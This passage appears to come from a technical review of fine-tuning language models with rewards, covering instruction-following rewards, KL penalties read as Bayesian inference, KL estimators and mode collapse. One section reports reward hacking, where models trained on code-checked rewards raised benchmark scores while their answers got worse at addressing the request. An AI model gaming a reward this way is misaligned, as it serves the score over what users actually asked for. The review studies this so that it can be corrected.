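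Judging one requirement at a time is often easier than judging a whole answer. Dash and colleagues measured this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. It approved 55% of the answers that met every requirement when it judged each answer as a whole, but recognised 86% of the met requirements when it judged them individually. A drawback of scoring requirements separately is that incomplete answers earn partial credit. The wording of a criterion also affects the judgement. Mehta and colleagues describe a judge that failed a poem for alliteration because it contained the words "his heart", until the criterion's author specified what counted as alliteration.

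### Results on instruction-following

These rewards work well by their own measure. The table gives one result from each study, as a percentage. The rows are not comparable because the models and grading rules differ.

| Study | Model | Training prompts | Source of the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VerIF* | Tülu 3 SFT (8B) | 22,000 | code and a judge | IFEval | 68.4 | 84.5 |
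| *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* | Tülu 3 DPO (8B) | 60,000–100,000 | code | IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| Ren and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | about 20,000 | code and a classifier | IFEval | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| Dash and colleagues | Command R7B | 56,339 | a judge with a checklist | IFEval | 73.9 | 85.0 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | about 900 | a judge with expert criteria | held-out prompts | 57.9 | 73.4 |

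The instructions for *VerIF* have 6.2 conditions on average. To keep the combinations realistic, the researchers started from existing answers and had a language model describe conditions that those answers already met. GRPO then sampled 16 answers per prompt. Both parts of the reward, the judge and the code, contributed. The IFEval score was 74.7% without the judge and 76.2% without the code. Having QwQ-32B check everything gave 81.7%. Although the training data contained only single exchanges in English, accuracy on the third turn of multilingual conversations rose from 40.3% to 54.0%. But the judge occupied eight GPUs, and waiting for its scores took about 80% of the training time.

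Dash and colleagues can measure how much an imperfect judge worsens the results of training, because code can check all of their conditions. Training with the code's verdicts gave 88.9%, about four points more than training with the best judge's. Training brought no improvement when the untrained Command R7B itself was the judge.

Mehta and colleagues, who work at the data company Surge AI, needed far fewer prompts, but experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each one. Their results all come from a single training run, which also raised the model's scores on two tests by other teams, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge.

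Some of the gains on IFEval come from practising the same kinds of condition that the test contains. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* addresses this with IFBench, which tests 58 other kinds of condition. Its Tülu model's score on IFBench rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. The paper also compares GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Both methods started from the same model and used the same prompts and checks. GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO 79.7%, but the difference on IFBench was small, at 30.6% against 29.3%.

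A more serious objection is that answers can get worse in ways the score does not measure. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models in five configurations on 95,373 prompts. With code checks as the reward, the average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but a language model's rating of how well the answers addressed the actual request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

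Their remedy adds a bonus to the reward based on the reference model's probabilities. Before training, the reference model answers each request twice, with and without the conditions. They then measure how probable the reference model finds each answer given the request alone, averaged per token, and use the two values as the ends of a range. During training, an answer whose probability falls within the range earns a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one condition. An answer above the range earns nothing, because rewarding probability without a ceiling had led to repetitive text. With this change, the IFBench score rose only to 34.6%, but the quality rating held at 4.6. On three other benchmarks with broader criteria, this version beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the version trained with code checks alone did so in 14.

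*VerIF* reports no such general loss. Its Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of overall helpfulness, rose from 7.9 to 22.0, although its other model's score fell from 16.6 to 15.5. The damage seems to depend on what the reward covers, since judges assessed content and style in *VerIF*, whereas Yoon and colleagues' baseline rewarded only what code could check.

### Why a developer might prefer the score

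Reward maximisation is appealing partly because it requires little. Ren and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because it needs only instructions and a way to score the answers, without examples of good answers to imitate. Reward maximisation also needs less computation per sample than distribution matching, which requires the ratio P(x)/π(x) and an estimate of Z.

Estimating Z is a fairly small burden, since it is one fixed number. The ratio between the two models' probabilities is a bigger problem for long outputs. If the probabilities differ by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the ratio over 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, whereas a reward bounded between 0 and 1 stays in that range however long the output is.

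Korbak and colleagues, who compared the two approaches, concede that reward maximisation has a richer "arsenal" of algorithms than the distributional family. Developers have also run these algorithms on very large models. DeepSeek used GRPO for its V3 model, and Mehta and colleagues report that a GRPO run on GLM 4.6, a model with 355 billion parameters, raised its pass rate on simulated office tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%. Korbak and colleagues tested their baseline on a model with 117 million parameters. These advantages are a good reason to choose reward maximisation today, but they reflect where the engineering effort has gone and are weak evidence of which objective is better.

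A stronger argument is that maximising a score lets the model move far from its original behaviour. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, with rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the model began to reflect on its work and try alternative approaches during training, without any examples of this to imitate. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute the emergence of long chains of reasoning to rewards for outcomes. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so when training R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training. The first stage of reinforcement learning used only rule-based rewards, including one for consistent language, and a later stage added learned preference rewards for helpfulness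 and safety (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024).

A target that stays close to the original model can limit how much the pass rate improves. Suppose, for example, that a model writes long solutions 1% of the time and short ones otherwise. Long solutions are right 80% of the time and short ones 10%, so the pass rate is 10.7%. Assume that training can change how often the model writes each kind but not how reliable each kind is. Filtering keeps only the correct solutions, in their original proportions, so 7.5% of the filtered distribution is long. A model that matches this share passes only 15% of the time, while one that maximises the score always writes long solutions and passes 80% of the time. The developer could repeat the filtering with the trained model as the new reference, which would raise the share of long solutions to 39% and then 84%. But each round moves the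 model further from the original, and staying close to the original was the reason for choosing this target.

Some tasks require a smaller change. *VerIF* found that its starting models scored over 20 points higher on IFEval with 64 attempts at each prompt than with one. The models could already produce many of the answers they needed, and training had to make them do so more reliably.

Users rarely care whether a model stays close to the reference model. Someone who asks for three bullet points about Paris wants a good answer with three bullet points, even if the reference model was unlikely to produce one. Some developers therefore drop the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the reference model. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* sets it to zero when training base models, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it for mathematics. But Yoon and colleagues' results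 suggest that closeness to the reference model can be a proxy for qualities that nobody thought to score. The benefit of staying close then depends on how much of what users want is already in the reward.

### One good answer

For many tasks, a user wants a single good answer, and how often the model would produce each acceptable one does not matter. Korbak and colleagues, who oppose plain reward maximisation, concede in their paper on the Bayesian interpretation that there is a case for caring only about the best output in translation or summarisation. But they give two reasons for keeping the whole distribution.

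One drawback of maximising a score is that it can remove information about a model's uncertainty. If a model gives the same answer in 95 samples out of 100, that answer is probably more reliable than one it gives in 40, and Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that larger models' estimates of this kind are often well calibrated. Someone who uses a model for high-stakes decisions could refer the doubtful cases to a person. If training has pushed the model towards one answer per question, its samples will agree whether that answer is right or wrong, so they can't be used to identify doubtful cases. A developer could, however, train a separate model to estimate confidence.

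Their other reason is that the single most likely output is often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution do better. In translation, minimum Bayes risk decoding compares many candidates and picks the one that agrees best with the rest. In question answering, self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. This is a weaker answer to the case for maximising a score, because a model's most likely output need not have the highest reward. A translation model's most likely sentence may be bad because nobody trained the model on a measure of quality. The point still applies when the reward is unreliable, since voting can correct occasional mistakes only if the samples differ.

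## The view that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is Bayesian inference

Developers who subtract a KL penalty from the average reward maximise

J(π) = (average of r(x) over the trained model's outputs) − β × KL(π‖a)

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which looks like reward maximisation with a correction, is better understood as Bayesian inference. Their argument starts from an identity that takes five lines to prove.

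### The identity

J(π) = Σₓ π(x) r(x) − β Σₓ π(x) log( π(x) / a(x) )

= β Σₓ π(x) [ r(x)/β − log( π(x) / a(x) ) ]

= β Σₓ π(x) log( a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / π(x) )

= β Σₓ π(x) log( Z p(x) / π(x) )

= β log Z − β KL(π‖p)

The first line writes out the averages, and the second factors β out of the sum. The third rewrites r(x)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β) to combine the terms under one logarithm. The fourth introduces the tilted distribution p(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z. In the last line, log Z comes out of the sum because it is the same for every output, and the remaining sum is the negative reverse KL divergence.

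Since Z does not depend on the trained model, raising J is the same as lowering KL(π‖p). J reaches its maximum, β log Z, only when π = p. If the network cannot represent p exactly, the optimum is the distribution it can represent with the lowest reverse KL, KL(π‖p).

If the three passing outputs among Dymetman's five have a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and β is 0.455, then exp(1/β) is 9. Multiplying the passing probabilities by 9 gives 0.90, 1.98 and 1.62, while the failing ones stay at 0.25 each. Dividing by the total, Z = 5, gives the target distribution (0.18, 0.396, 0.324, 0.05, 0.05), which has a pass rate of 90%.

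| Model | Average reward | KL from the reference model | J | KL from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Target | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.732 | 0 |
| Filtered distribution | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.685 | 0.105 |
| Output 2 every time | 1.00 | 1.514 | 0.311 | 0.926 |

In every row, J equals 0.732 minus 0.455 times the last column, up to rounding. A model that always produces output 2 gets the full reward but has a lower J than the untrained reference model.

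### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true), then rescales the products to sum to 1. The formula for p has the same form, with a(x) as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood.

Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 and introduce a binary variable that equals 1 with probability exp(r(x)), which makes exp(r(x)) an actual likelihood. A probability cannot exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or negative. Developers can always ensure this by subtracting a constant from every reward, which changes Z but not the target distribution.

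In the five-output example, a passing output then has reward 0 and a failing one −1. With β at 0.455, suppose a signal light always comes on for a passing output and comes on one time in nine for a failing one. If someone draws an output from the reference model without looking at it and the light comes on, the probability that it was output 1 is 0.10/(0.50 + 0.50/9) = 0.18, as in the target.

For real language models nobody can compute the posterior by summing over all outputs. Variational inference is a standard remedy: choose a family of manageable distributions and find the member closest to the posterior. Statisticians do this by maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound, which here is J/β. Dividing the identity by β shows why it is a bound:

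log Z = J(π)/β + KL(π‖p)

A KL divergence is never negative, so J/β is a lower bound on log Z. On this reading, training a language model with a KL penalty is variational inference, where the variational family is the set of distributions the network can represent.

The interpretation is most natural when the reward is a log probability. If r(x) is the log probability that text x is inoffensive and β is 1, the posterior is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Z is then the probability that a text from the reference model is inoffensive.

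### Roots in control theory

The KL penalty was used in control theory before it was used with language models. Korbak and colleagues, in their comparison of reward maximisation and distribution matching, trace it to KL-control, which Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen developed. KL-control penalises a controller both for reaching bad states and for pushing a system away from how it would behave on its own, with the push measured by KL divergence. The best controller reweights the system's natural trajectories by the exponential of minus their total penalty for bad states, just as the optimal policy under a KL penalty reweights the original language model's outputs by an exponential of their reward.

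According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), Natasha Jaques and colleagues first applied the KL penalty to sequence models in 2017, and Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used it with human preferences in 2019. Ziegler's paper gave the formula for the optimum without deriving it. Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial set out control as inference, a general framework that treats choosing good actions as inferring which actions an optimal agent would have taken.

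*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof is mathematically the same as the basic justification of variational inference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley's paper was new mainly in its argument about what the identity means for language models.

### Defining the posterior and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues conclude that developers face two separate problems, modelling (choosing the posterior they want) and inference (producing samples from it). The terms come from probabilistic programming, where a user writes down a model and leaves the inference to a general-purpose algorithm. Advocates of distributional control separate specification from training in much the same way, but the Bayesian version offers more choice in both.

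Exponentiating the reward is the usual way to express a preference as evidence, but not the only one. For a chatbot that must never swear, Korbak and colleagues instead multiply a(x) by a filter b(x), which should be 1 if the output contains no curse and 0 if it does. The posterior is then the filtered distribution. Their text reverses this definition, assigning 1 to outputs that contain a curse, which would produce a chatbot that always swears.

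A developer can do the inference by training or by sampling. For the five-output target, rejection sampling would keep every passing output from the reference model and one in nine failing outputs, or 56% of all draws. More elaborate sampling methods steer the model while it writes. Training takes a lot of computation once, whereas sampling adds computation to every output, so a developer could try out a posterior by sampling from it and train only if the results were good.

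### The double dissociation argument

Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They call their argument a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for cases where damage to one part of the brain impairs one ability and spares another, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. Reward maximisation without a divergence term makes language models degenerate, they say, but divergence minimisation works well without reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises a reward.

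"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" cites studies of seven kinds of task, from translation to code generation, to support its claim that language models degenerate when trained without the penalty. It also argues that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because if one output has the highest reward, the optimal model produces only that output. With a pass-or-fail reward, however, every mixture of passing outputs is equally good, so the objective allows collapse without requiring it. Dropping the penalty may not reduce accuracy either. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, and the run without any KL penalty achieved the best test score. The case for keeping the penalty therefore depends on how much fluency and variety matter for the task.

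Generation with distributional control is the evidence that divergence minimisation works without reinforcement learning. It minimises forward KL and, according to Korbak and colleagues, gets results comparable to those of KL-penalised training. But its target still contains scores, because the detectors' outputs enter through the weights λ. Without the scores, the target would be the reference model and training would change nothing. Distributional control therefore shows that one can use scores without maximising their average, but it doesn't show that the reward is irrelevant.

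The comparison also leaves a second explanation open, because distributional control and KL-penalised training share a reference model as well as a divergence. Minimising a divergence preserves fluency only when the target includes a fluent reference model. If the target were proportional to exp(r(x)/β) alone, with a reward for containing the word "amazing", every string of tokens with that word would be equally probable. Almost all such strings are gibberish, so a model that matched this target perfectly would write gibberish too.

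So the argument supports a narrower conclusion than Korbak and colleagues draw. Staying close to the reference model preserves fluency and variety, the reward determines what changes, and reinforcement learning is one of several ways to combine the two.

They add that calling the method reinforcement learning is just a redescription, correct only for a specially constructed reward:

r′(x) = r(x) − β log( π(x) / a(x) )

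Unlike ordinary rewards, this reward depends on the model being trained, so the gradient of its average has an extra term for the change in the reward itself. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that this term, −β times the average of ∇ log π(x), is zero because probabilities sum to 1. Standard reinforcement learning code therefore optimises the penalised objective correctly. This makes KL-penalised training reinforcement learning in a fuller sense than the distributional policy gradient, which does not maximise an average reward.

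The mathematical equivalence of the two descriptions does not show which is better. The Bayesian description has the advantage of giving a reason for the penalty, which otherwise looks ad hoc, and it also covers methods that do not maximise any average reward.

### Whether a reward is evidence

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood comes from an account of how the data arose. For example, a doctor knows how often a test comes back positive in people with and without a disease. Fine-tuning a language model involves no comparable observation. The developer stipulates that the signal came on and that its probability given x was exp(r(x)/β). A different increasing function of the reward would give a different posterior.

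One reply is to choose rewards that have a probabilistic meaning. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are interested in whether fine-tuning can make a model behave as if it had learned some fact about the text it is predicting, so they need the Bayesian reading to be more than an analogy. In the chapter *Interactions with other approaches*, they suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward.

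Suppose people estimate a 90% probability that one output has the property and a 50% probability that another does. With log probabilities as rewards and β at 1, training should multiply the first output's probability relative to the second's by 1.8, as Bayes' rule requires. With the raw probabilities as rewards, the factor would be exp(0.4), or about 1.5. Even if the first output certainly had the property and the second certainly lacked it, the factor would be only 2.7, although the second output's probability should fall to zero. Using log probabilities as rewards works only as well as people can estimate the probabilities.

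The Bayesian view also leaves open what the model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues compare a reward for camera images that show a cat, which corresponds to a clear condition, with a reward for images that people find beautiful. Training on the second reward might condition the model on the world being more beautiful, or on what this particular rater likes. Both would fit the training rewards but could lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

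The coefficient β causes a related difficulty because it adjusts the strength of the evidence, and Bayes' rule has no such parameter. In the five-output example, β = 0.455 makes the signal nine times as likely for a passing output as for a failing one. Halving β squares the ratio to 81, as if the signal had been observed twice independently, and raises the target's pass rate from 90% to 98.8%. Doubling β reduces the ratio to 3 and the pass rate to 75%. A reader's comment on Hubinger and colleagues' chapter suggests that developers in practice use penalties so weak that they are treating each example as if they had seen it fifty times.

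Korbak and colleagues note that β can be absorbed into the reward, but this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reward's scale. They also admit that the Bayesian perspective offers limited guidance on choosing such settings. Dymetman's method gives β a meaning by deriving it from a desired pass rate, but that meaning comes from a constraint on the outputs rather than the strength of any evidence.

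Using the reference model as the prior is also open to question. The model writes about women 7.4% of the time, which reflects the frequency in its training data rather than anyone's estimate of how many biographies ought to be about women. For an agent that has to choose one action, staying close to the patterns of web text has no obvious value in itself, and developers who want variety could reward it directly.

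The best defence of the prior is that rewards are fallible. Yoon and colleagues' results suggested that closeness to the reference model can stand in for qualities that no reward covers. A reward model also needs to be accurate only on the kinds of text that the trained model produces, and this is easier to achieve if the penalty keeps the model near familiar text. This is a good reason for some penalty, especially with an unreliable reward, but it does not show that the exact Bayesian posterior is the right compromise.

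### Real training runs

The identity holds for any model at any point in training, but the trained model equals the posterior only at the optimum. If a developer stops early, the identity gives the size of the remaining gap but not its form. In the five-output example, the filtered distribution passes every time. A model that has only reached a 74% pass rate, but keeps the original proportions within the passing outputs and within the failing outputs, is equally far from the target, with J about 0.685 for both.

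Many developers rely on early stopping, or on PPO's limits on each update, instead of an explicit penalty. Hubinger and colleagues do not think the formal result covers these cases, but they suspect the difference matters little in practice. They cite an experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at the same KL divergence from the reference model, but did not improve the true reward that the score was meant to approximate. They also acknowledge that models trained with reinforcement learning often lose variety in a way the posterior would not.

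Yuntao Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that the average reward during training rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖a). Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their Bayesian account does not explain why.

A short calculation goes some way towards an explanation. Write λ for 1/β and V for the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution. As λ increases, the average reward rises at rate V and the divergence from the reference model rises at rate λV. If V stays roughly constant, the total gain in reward is λV and the divergence is λ²V/2, so

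gain in reward = √(2V × KL)

In the five-output example, V starts at 0.25. The formula predicts a gain of 0.31 when the target's pass rate is 80% and 0.43 when it is 90%, and the actual gains are 0.30 and 0.40. A sequence of posteriors with ever weaker penalties would therefore produce roughly the pattern that Bai and colleagues saw, but a single training run may not pass through those posteriors. Almost any small change to a model also produces a square-root relationship, because the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change and the divergence in proportion to its square. The square root is therefore compatible with the Bayesian reading but is not much evidence for it.

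### Estimating the penalty

A more practical problem is that developers often do not optimise the objective in the identity. They cannot compute KL(π‖a) exactly, so they estimate it from sampled outputs, one token at a time. Shah and colleagues examine the two most common estimators. If ρ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained model, then

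K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The trained model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. K1 is 0.693 for the first token and −0.405 for the second, while K3 is 0.193 and 0.095 respectively. Both average 0.144, the true KL divergence, but K3 is never negative and varies much less.

However, training depends on the gradient, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, where the software treats it as a fixed score, or add it to the loss, where the software differentiates it. Shah and colleagues derived the average gradient for each combination of estimator and placement, and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, using fresh samples for every update.

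| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | that of KL(a‖π) for each token | stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but no effective penalty, because its gradient, ∇ log π, averages to zero. K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, penalises the divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the identity. With this penalty, if the five outputs were single tokens, the same reward and β of 0.455 would give a pass rate of 82% instead of 90%. For longer outputs, the updates need not be the gradient of any single objective, so there may be no target distribution.

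The choice also affected accuracy. With β at 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on two mathematics tests was 6% higher, in relative terms, with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. The Llama model gained more in mathematics (16%) than in the sciences (4%). Shah and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, but they recommend using the correct gradient by default. When the samples come from an older version of the model, as in most large training runs, none of the four combinations gives the correct gradient. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still kept training stable in runs that were unstable without a penalty.

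This is the strongest objection to the Bayesian view as a description of current practice. The theorem is correct, but a developer who runs GRPO with its usual settings is not approximating its posterior. When samples come from the current policy, a simple fix is to put the K1 estimate of the KL divergence in the reward, which restores the correct gradient.

### Sampling from the posterior without training

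If KL-penalised training only approximates a posterior, other ways of approximating it should also work. Hwang and colleagues apply this idea to agents, language models that take a series of actions such as searching an online shop and clicking on products. Many of the best models are available only through a provider's interface, so outside developers cannot train them with reinforcement learning. Hwang and colleagues therefore leave the model unchanged and sample from the posterior over its trajectories, which are complete sequences of actions and results.

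The Agentic Monte Carlo method runs 15 attempts at a task in parallel. A smaller model, trained on earlier attempts, predicts how much more reward each unfinished attempt will earn. At one or two chosen steps, the method uses these predictions to weight the attempts and draws 15 from the current set with replacement, so promising attempts tend to be copied and poor ones dropped. If success earns a single reward of 1 and β is 1, an attempt with a 60% chance of success gets 1.7 times the weight of one with a 10% chance. With perfect predictions and enough parallel attempts, the results would follow the posterior.

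The table compares the method with a single attempt and with the best of 15 independent attempts, for two OpenAI models on simulated shopping (WebShop), science experiments (SciWorld) and crafting in a game (TextCraft).

| Task | Model | One attempt | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
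| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from making 15 attempts, and resampling adds a smaller amount in five of the six rows. Hwang and colleagues compare the method with GRPO on SciWorld. When both started from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Agentic Monte Carlo overtook GRPO once it used 25 attempts. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, it needed 5 attempts to beat a GRPO-trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but GPT-5.1 is already a far stronger model.

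These results show that the Bayesian view can lead to useful algorithms, but they are a weak test of whether training and sampling reach the same distribution. The scores in the table are for the best of the 15 final attempts, which is not a typical draw from the posterior. The predictor is trained to estimate the expected future reward, whereas the exact method requires the logarithm of an average of exponentials. The GRPO scores come from another team's paper, and GRPO's usual penalty corresponds to a different target. A direct test would train a model with the correct gradient, sample from the posterior at the same β, and compare how often each kind of output appears.

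The one failure in the table illustrates the difference between sampling from a posterior and finding the best output. If one attempt is certain to succeed and another is certain to fail, keeping the better one always succeeds. Resampling at β = 1 raises the average success rate from 50% to 73%, as the posterior requires, but 7% of the time it draws the failing attempt twice and loses the good one. Hwang and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with GPT-5.1 on TextCraft, where most attempts were already good and the predictor distinguished poorly between them.

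## Does a model degenerate when the reference anchor is dropped?

Setting β to 0 removes the KL penalty and leaves plain reward maximisation. Korbak and colleagues predict that a language model will degenerate under this objective, yet many developers have used it since 2025 to train strong reasoning models. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as degeneration. A model can stop writing fluently, repeat a few outputs, or lose skills that the training did not exercise, and any of these can happen without the others.

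### A linear objective

The prediction follows because the average reward, Σ π(x) R(x), is linear in the model's probabilities. Suppose a grader gives output 1 in the five-output example a score of 1, outputs 2 and 3 a score of 0.9, and the failing outputs 0. Moving one percentage point of probability from output 2 to output 1 raises the average by 0.001, whether output 1 has a probability of 10% or 98%, so the average is highest when output 1 has all the probability. With a KL penalty, each further shift toward output 1 adds more to the penalty than the last. At β = 0.455, the best distribution gives output 1 only 21%, while outputs 2 and 3 get 37% and 30%.

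With a 0/1 reward, every distribution over the three passing outputs has an average reward of 1, whether the model keeps their original proportions, produces each a third of the time, or always produces output 2. Dymetman points out that even a tiny penalty breaks this tie in favour of the filtered distribution, but the tie remains when β is exactly 0.

With the graded scores, trying a wider range of outputs during training would not change the optimum. Even if a developer sampled every output equally often and learned all five scores exactly, always producing output 1 would still give the highest average score. A perfect reward would not change the optimum either, because a fixed score for one output cannot depend on how often the model produces it.

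### Drift among equally good outputs

When several outputs tie, the result depends on how training proceeds. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove that an ideal update, which raises the average reward while staying close to the current model, multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same reward by the same factor. In the five-output example, with a weight of 1 on closeness, this update multiplies the passing probabilities by 1.41 and the failing ones by 0.59. The pass rate rises from 50% to 71%, and output 2 remains 2.2 times as probable as output 1. Repeating the update leads to the filtered distribution. The result therefore still depends on the reference model, because training started from it, even though it does not appear in the objective.

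Real training adjusts a network's parameters rather than the probabilities themselves, and this can favour outputs that are already common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model with one adjustable number, or logit, per output, whose probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, then for any two outputs i and j

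rate of change of log(πᵢ/πⱼ) = πᵢAᵢ − πⱼAⱼ

where A is the advantage, here an output's reward minus the current average. Two passing outputs have the same advantage, but the product is larger for the more common one, so its lead grows. The table applies this equation to the five-output example and compares the results with the tilted distributions that have the same pass rates.

| Output | Reference model | Trained to 90% | Tilted to 90% | Trained to 99% | Tilted to 99% |
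|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (passes) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 2 (passes) | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 3 (passes) | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 4 and 5 (fail), each | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| KL from the reference model | 0 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

With unlimited training, output 2 would end up with all the probability. But the drift slows, because the advantage of a passing output shrinks towards zero as the pass rate approaches 100%. Reaching a 99% pass rate takes about seven times as long as reaching 90%, so stopping early avoids much of the drift.

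Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is a structural consequence of maximising average reward, whatever the algorithm, but their theorem supports a narrower claim. It covers a model with a separate logit for each output, whereas a language model's outputs share parameters. Huang and colleagues' ideal update also raises the same average reward without drift. When rewards are equal, the objective permits collapse, but the drift towards it comes from how updates change the model.

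In a small experiment by Sinha and colleagues, an agent moves through a grid to one of two equally rewarded endpoints, one with 35 paths leading to it and the other with 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus, which rewards a more spread-out distribution, reached both endpoints early in training but ended up at the one with more paths almost every time. Training might likewise favour an answer just because a language model can phrase it in many ways.

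Random sampling also reduces variety. Suppose a model produces two outputs equally often and both earn the same reward. By chance, a batch contains more of one than the other, and the update moves the model to 60% and 40%. Either output is equally likely to gain, so the expected probability of each is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. The next batch comes from the changed model, so these losses build up. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, expected entropy falls this way even when every output earns a reward of −1 and the most common outputs are therefore punished most often. In their experiments, methods that reduce noise in the updates, such as subtracting a baseline, also slowed the loss of entropy.

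### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of its outcome to cancel the advantage of common outputs. An outcome with probability πᵢ then contributes πᵢ × rᵢ/πᵢ = rᵢ to the average update, and training settles when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. In practice, the method estimates the probabilities from a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose each correct answer has a reward of 1, and 12 of 16 answers give one correct solution while 4 give another. Each copy of the first then gets a scaled reward of 1.33 and each copy of the second gets 4, so the total reward for each solution is 16.

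Inverse probability scaling divides the plain reward by the model's probability, so all outputs with the same reward end up equally probable. In open-ended writing, most of those outputs would be gibberish, so the method suits tasks with a limited set of distinct answers. The distributional policy gradient also divides by the model's probability, but it starts from P(x), which includes the reference model.

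The researchers tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, and measured what share of the valid answers its samples covered. FlowRL, another method in the comparison, trains the model towards a distribution based on the reward.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
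| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas that fit observations | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but 43.9% is the best result from the 15 settings the researchers tried on the first task, and the worst was 17.6%. All the methods kept a KL penalty, so the results support the correction but don't show what happens without an anchor.

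### The comparison on GPT-2

In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues tested models without an anchor by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 17 pointwise constraints. Nine required a particular word, four required at least one word from a list on a topic such as politics, and four required a particular label from a classifier. They compared distributional control with three forms of reward maximisation: REINFORCE with φ(x) as the reward, REINFORCE with P(x) = a(x)φ(x) as the reward, and PPO with a KL penalty. For the "very positive" classifier, they counted how often whole outputs recurred among 10,000 samples from each model.

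| Method | Beginning of an output | Copies in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE on φ(x) | "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance" | 1 |
| REINFORCE on P(x) | "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" | 10,000 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | the same sentence | 4,418 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | "Be the first to know." | 3,560 |
| Distributional control | "This book is incredibly rich, entertaining, and extremely enjoyable" | 1 |

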